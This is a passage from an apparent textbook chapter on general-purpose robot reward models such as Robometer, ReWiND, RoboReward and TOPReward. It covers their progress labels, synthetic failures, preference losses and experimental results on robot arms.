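Some of this gap comes from the amount of data, because the simulated people made ten pizzas and the participants made three. The simulated people also gave feedback at every step and never pressed the wrong button, while the participants pressed when they chose to and occasionally needed a reminder from a second robot. Candon and colleagues fitted β separately for each participant's buttons and actions, but had only one practice pizza to fit it on.

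## Progress labels and comparisons in the Robometer reward model

Most of the methods so far learn a reward for one task at a time, so every new task needs new feedback. A general-purpose reward model is meant to avoid this. It is a single neural network that takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the spot", and estimates how much of the task is done. Its training data come from other robots and other tasks, and its users hope it can also score tasks outside that data.

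### Progress labels from demonstrations

Such a model needs progress labels for a huge number of videos. Demonstrations provide them for free. If a demonstration has T frames and ends with the task complete, frame t gets the label t/T. In a ten-frame video of an arm carrying a cup to its spot, frame 4 gets 0.4 and frame 10 gets 1. (The value function in RECAP, which predicts how many steps remain, estimates much the same thing.)

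The rule assumes that the demonstrator works at a steady pace and that the recording stops when the task is done. But operators often let the recording run afterward while the arm returns to rest. Robometer's developers watched ten videos from each data source, marked where the task was finished, and usually set the end at 80% to 95% of the recording. This took about two minutes per source.

The rule gives wrong labels for failed attempts. Suppose the arm carries the cup halfway, drops it at frame 5 and moves about aimlessly until frame 10. The rule would label the last frame 1, as if the cup had arrived. Labelling every frame 0, as TaRL does, would be wrong for the first five frames. The right labels would rise to about 0.5 and then fall, but somebody would have to watch the video to decide where and by how much. Developers therefore tended to leave failures out and train only on demonstrations,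 in which progress never goes down.

### Turning successes into failures

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) simulates failures by cutting a demonstration video at a random frame and appending some of the preceding frames in reverse order. If the cut comes just after the gripper closes on a cup, the result looks like a grasp followed by a drop. The progress labels reverse too, so in a ten-frame video with a cut at frame 6 and three rewound frames, they rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The model also trains on videos paired with the instruction for a different task, with every frame labelled 0.

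The researchers tested the model by having it rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct order, which fell to 0.56 without rewinding. Only the first frame carries a position marker, to keep the network from reading progress off a frame's position in the video. Marking every frame made the model look better on successful demonstrations but made it worse at ranking attempts.

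An hour of practice with ReWiND's reward raised a physical two-armed robot's average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still reset the scene and signalled each success. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward did not help a policy that confidently carried out the wrong task.

Rewinding only produces failures that look like a success in reverse, so it can't show the arm picking up a bowl instead of the cup. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases by changing the instruction instead of the video. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, language models write other instructions that the robot's actions don't satisfy, such as cleaning the pot, or only partly satisfy, such as putting the pepper on a shelf. The method also cuts successful videos short. The model learns from about 45,000 examples to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5.

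The artificial failures reduced the average error of the smaller of two RoboReward models from 1.45 points to 0.85 on a benchmark of 2,831 videos with human-checked labels. They made almost no difference on videos from one robot setup, for which the training data already contained real failures. Those real failures were apparently not enough to teach the model about failures on other setups.

Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a physical arm on two tasks. The table shows success rates over 20 trials. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model for reasoning about robots.

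| Who or what gave the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

### A million trajectories and three losses

Rewinding and relabelling substitute for real failures. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues wanted to use real failures too. Their paper *Robometer*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026, builds on the observation that a failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame but easy to rank below a successful one.

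Their dataset, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people. About 846,000 come from collections of demonstrations. Another 140,000 come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and almost three-quarters of those are simulated. The model itself is a modified version of Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal lengths prevent it from using a video's length as a clue to its quality. The training objective is the sum of three losses:

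L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference.

- The progress loss compares the model's estimate for each frame of the first video with the label t/T. The estimate is a probability for each of ten levels of progress, and the model's output is their average.
- The success loss covers a yes-or-no prediction for each frame, with "yes" correct only once the task is complete.
- The preference loss is −log P(better video), where P is the probability the model gives to the video that carries out the instruction better.

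A failed attempt without progress labels contributes to training only through the preference loss. The same is true of some demonstrations. In one collection of 108,000, the recordings end at such unpredictable times that the developers used them only for comparisons.

Robometer takes both videos as input together and predicts the preference between them directly, whereas T-REX and Christiano and colleagues' method score each clip separately. When Robometer's developers tried separate scores instead, the model became much worse at ranking attempts.

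When a robot practises, its reward comes from the progress and success that Robometer predicts from a single video, not from the predicted preference. The comparisons affect progress and success only because all three predictions share most of the network. No loss directly requires the model to predict less progress for an unlabelled failure than for a success, so whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

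### Pairs that need no new answers

Liang and colleagues make the pairs in three ways:

1. They pair two attempts at the same task with different outcomes, such as a demonstration and a failure, or two attempts with different grades. The better outcome wins.
2. They pair videos of two different tasks and give the model the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress label of 0 in every frame.
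3. They pair a stretch of a demonstration with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards. The forward version wins, and the labels in the other fall wherever it runs in reverse.

Nobody has to answer a preference query, but the first kind of pair still relies on earlier judgements. In one dataset, people had graded each attempt while evaluating robot policies. In another, a vision-language model had labelled the attempts for success, and the developers discarded 45% of the trajectories after a second model checked them. Some of the simulated failures come from replaying demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, much as D-REX adds noise to a cloned policy's actions.

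### What the comparisons added

The developers tested Robometer on new recordings from six scenes at three institutions. The main measure is Kendall's tau, which shows how well the model's final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and about 0 for random scores. Suppose the model scores a failed attempt 0.3, a mediocre one 0.7 and a successful one 0.6. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

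The table shows tau for three versions of the model. It also shows the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos, and the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures.

| Training | Kendall's tau | Correlation with time | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
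| Failed attempts added | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

If there were no ties, these values of tau would mean that the model ordered 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. (The text of *Robometer* gives 0.66 for the full model, but its tables give 0.64.) More than half of the improvement came from comparisons between different tasks and with rewound videos, before the model was trained on any failed attempts. Training the full model without rewound videos lowered tau to 0.48, a larger drop than leaving out either of the other kinds of pair caused.

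The correlation with time hardly changed, although many earlier tests of progress models relied on it. It uses only successful videos, so a model that output only the elapsed time would score 1. The version trained only on progress labels did very well on this measure but still gave failures almost the same final score as successes.

The amount of data also mattered. Trained on RoboReward's data alone, Robometer had a tau of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the RoboReward model of the same size. With the larger RBM-1M dataset, its tau was 0.09 higher. But a large dataset was not enough by itself. A scaled-up version of ReWiND's network, trained on all of RBM-1M without starting from a pretrained vision-language model, scored 0.01.

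### Forty-five minutes of practice

The main robot test measured whether Robometer's rewards help a robot learn. A Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm started with π0, a general robot policy that succeeded in 20% of trials. A smaller network then learned through reinforcement learning to steer π0. At each step, the reward was −1 plus Robometer's estimate of progress, and the attempt ended when the predicted chance of success passed 60%.

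The −1 keeps the robot from delaying the end of the task, which is the problem in Knox and colleagues' example. With progress alone, a robot could hold the bowl just above the table and collect 0.9 per step for as long as it waited, but with the −1 it loses 0.1 per step.

After about 45 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. During practice, people only had to reset the scene. In a second test, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. A vision-language model divided the task into two stages, and the reward model determined when the robot moved to the second. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

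Most of the difference came from RoboReward's false reports of success. In the bowl task, RoboReward reported success 51 times during practice, and 45 of those reports were false, often because the robot had moved some other object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all real. In the corn task, RoboReward often counted corn that had landed beside the pot as a success. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues trained it to score finished attempts, not to decide when an attempt is over.

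Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 85% against 55% means 17 successes against 11. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The gap in the corn task, 14 against 4, is much harder to attribute to chance. But *Robometer* reports no repeated training runs on the physical robot, so we can't tell how much these results would vary between runs.

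The developers also tested offline learning, in which the policy trains only on recorded demonstrations and failures. On a task of putting bread in an oven, the success rate was 85% with Robometer's reward, compared with 50% with RoboReward and 55% with a plain success signal. In a more cluttered scene, where the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, the rates were 15%, 0% and 5% respectively. The paper summarises this as an average improvement of 2.4 times over the best alternative, but in the cluttered scene the robot succeeded only three times with Robometer and once with the best alternative.

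Robometer can also select training data. It picked 100 relevant segments for each of two tasks from recordings of a robot doing assorted tasks. Policies trained on these segments succeeded 65% and 70% of the time, while the best other selection method reached 15% on each task. Some of the other methods also selected mostly relevant segments, but more of their segments showed failed or clumsy attempts than Robometer's did.

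### TOPReward and the probability of one word

Training on a million trajectories may not be necessary if a general vision-language model can already recognise a finished task. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) give such a model the video so far and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, then ask whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". The reward from Singh and colleagues' success classifier has the same form, but TOPReward needs no training. Asking the model for a percentage works much worse with open models, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in producing accurate numbers.

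The TOPReward and Robometer papers each compare the two methods and reach opposite conclusions. Both comparisons use the same open model with 8 billion parameters for TOPReward.

| Measure | Who ran the test | TOPReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with time in successful videos | TOPReward's developers | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Correlation with time in successful videos | Robometer's developers | 0.40 | 0.94 |
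| Chance of scoring a success above a failure | TOPReward's developers | 94% | 93% |
| Kendall's tau for attempts of different quality | Robometer's developers | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The videos and the type of correlation differed, and the setup may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues warn that TOPReward is sensitive to the choice of answer word and that formatting the prompt as a conversation can greatly reduce its accuracy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which requires that format, the correlation with time was only 0.43 on another set of videos.

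TOPReward has less evidence from robots. Chen and colleagues used it to give more weight to the useful parts of 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks, then trained policies by imitation. With ten trials per task and credit for partial success, these policies scored a total of 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 for ordinary behaviour cloning. This shows that TOPReward can pick out good parts of demonstrations, but not whether a robot that practises against the reward would find ways to exploit it.

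### Tests by other groups in late 2026

The drawer experiment in *CriticHack* tested practice with Robometer as the reward model and got worse results than Robometer's developers had. Luo and colleagues report that wrong-object failures increased in all five training runs in their main comparison. These failures also increased when they used the recipe from the Robometer paper, including the penalty per step and the 60% threshold. The Robometer paper reports no false successes with the bowl, but opening the wrong drawer of the same cabinet looks much more like success than moving the wrong object on a table does.

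Other groups have built tests for errors that a correlation with time cannot reveal. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a robot that sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain, so a score based on movement or elapsed time would rise even though the task failed. The survey introduces a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robot policies, including failures, retries and recoveries, and grades each final state as no, partial or full success. *FailBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can judge success, partly with matched pairs of failures and successes from Robometer's test recordings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how rewording an instruction can change the reward for the same video.

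Newer models differ in how they use failures. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns its reward from successful demonstrations alone, while *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) concentrates on runs in which progress is lost and regained. VLAC, as described in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), avoids absolute labels by comparing the scene before and after a movement and predicting how much progress rose or fell.

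### Forces, rare failures and personal taste

A camera cannot record how firmly a gripper holds a cup. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may miss failures caused by contact forces or an unstable grasp until the effects become visible, for example when the cup falls. TaRL addresses this problem with touch sensors, but most recordings in a collection like RBM-1M have no touch data. Robometer also works from a small sample of frames, so in a long task it can lose track of an important early event.

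Rare failures are another weakness, because the training data contain few examples of them. In a test on 100 videos of seven tasks, Robometer detected an average of 77% of failures and raised a false alarm on 30% of successes. It did worst on folding a towel, where it detected 54% of failures. More data from the relevant setting can help. After further training on about 11,000 trajectories from a collection of robot failures, Kendall's tau on that collection rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The training took about eight hours on one graphics processor, but someone first had to collect and label the failures.

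Neither kind of training data reflects what a particular person likes. In the cup example, paths A and B both deliver the cup. If a dataset counts both as successes without grading them, Robometer's developers have no reason to rank one above the other, and the progress label t/T rises steadily throughout a recording of path B, even as the arm goes through the vase. The −1 per step then favors path B, because it is shorter and gets a smaller total penalty.

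The person could add "without touching the vase" to the instruction. This may work for a rule that is easy to state and to see on video, but the person would find it harder to say how wide a detour is worth the extra time. Two people who disagree about that would get the same reward from the same instruction. The preference loss could use their answers to a query comparing paths A and B, but the developers did not test whether a few such answers would change a model trained on a million trajectories.
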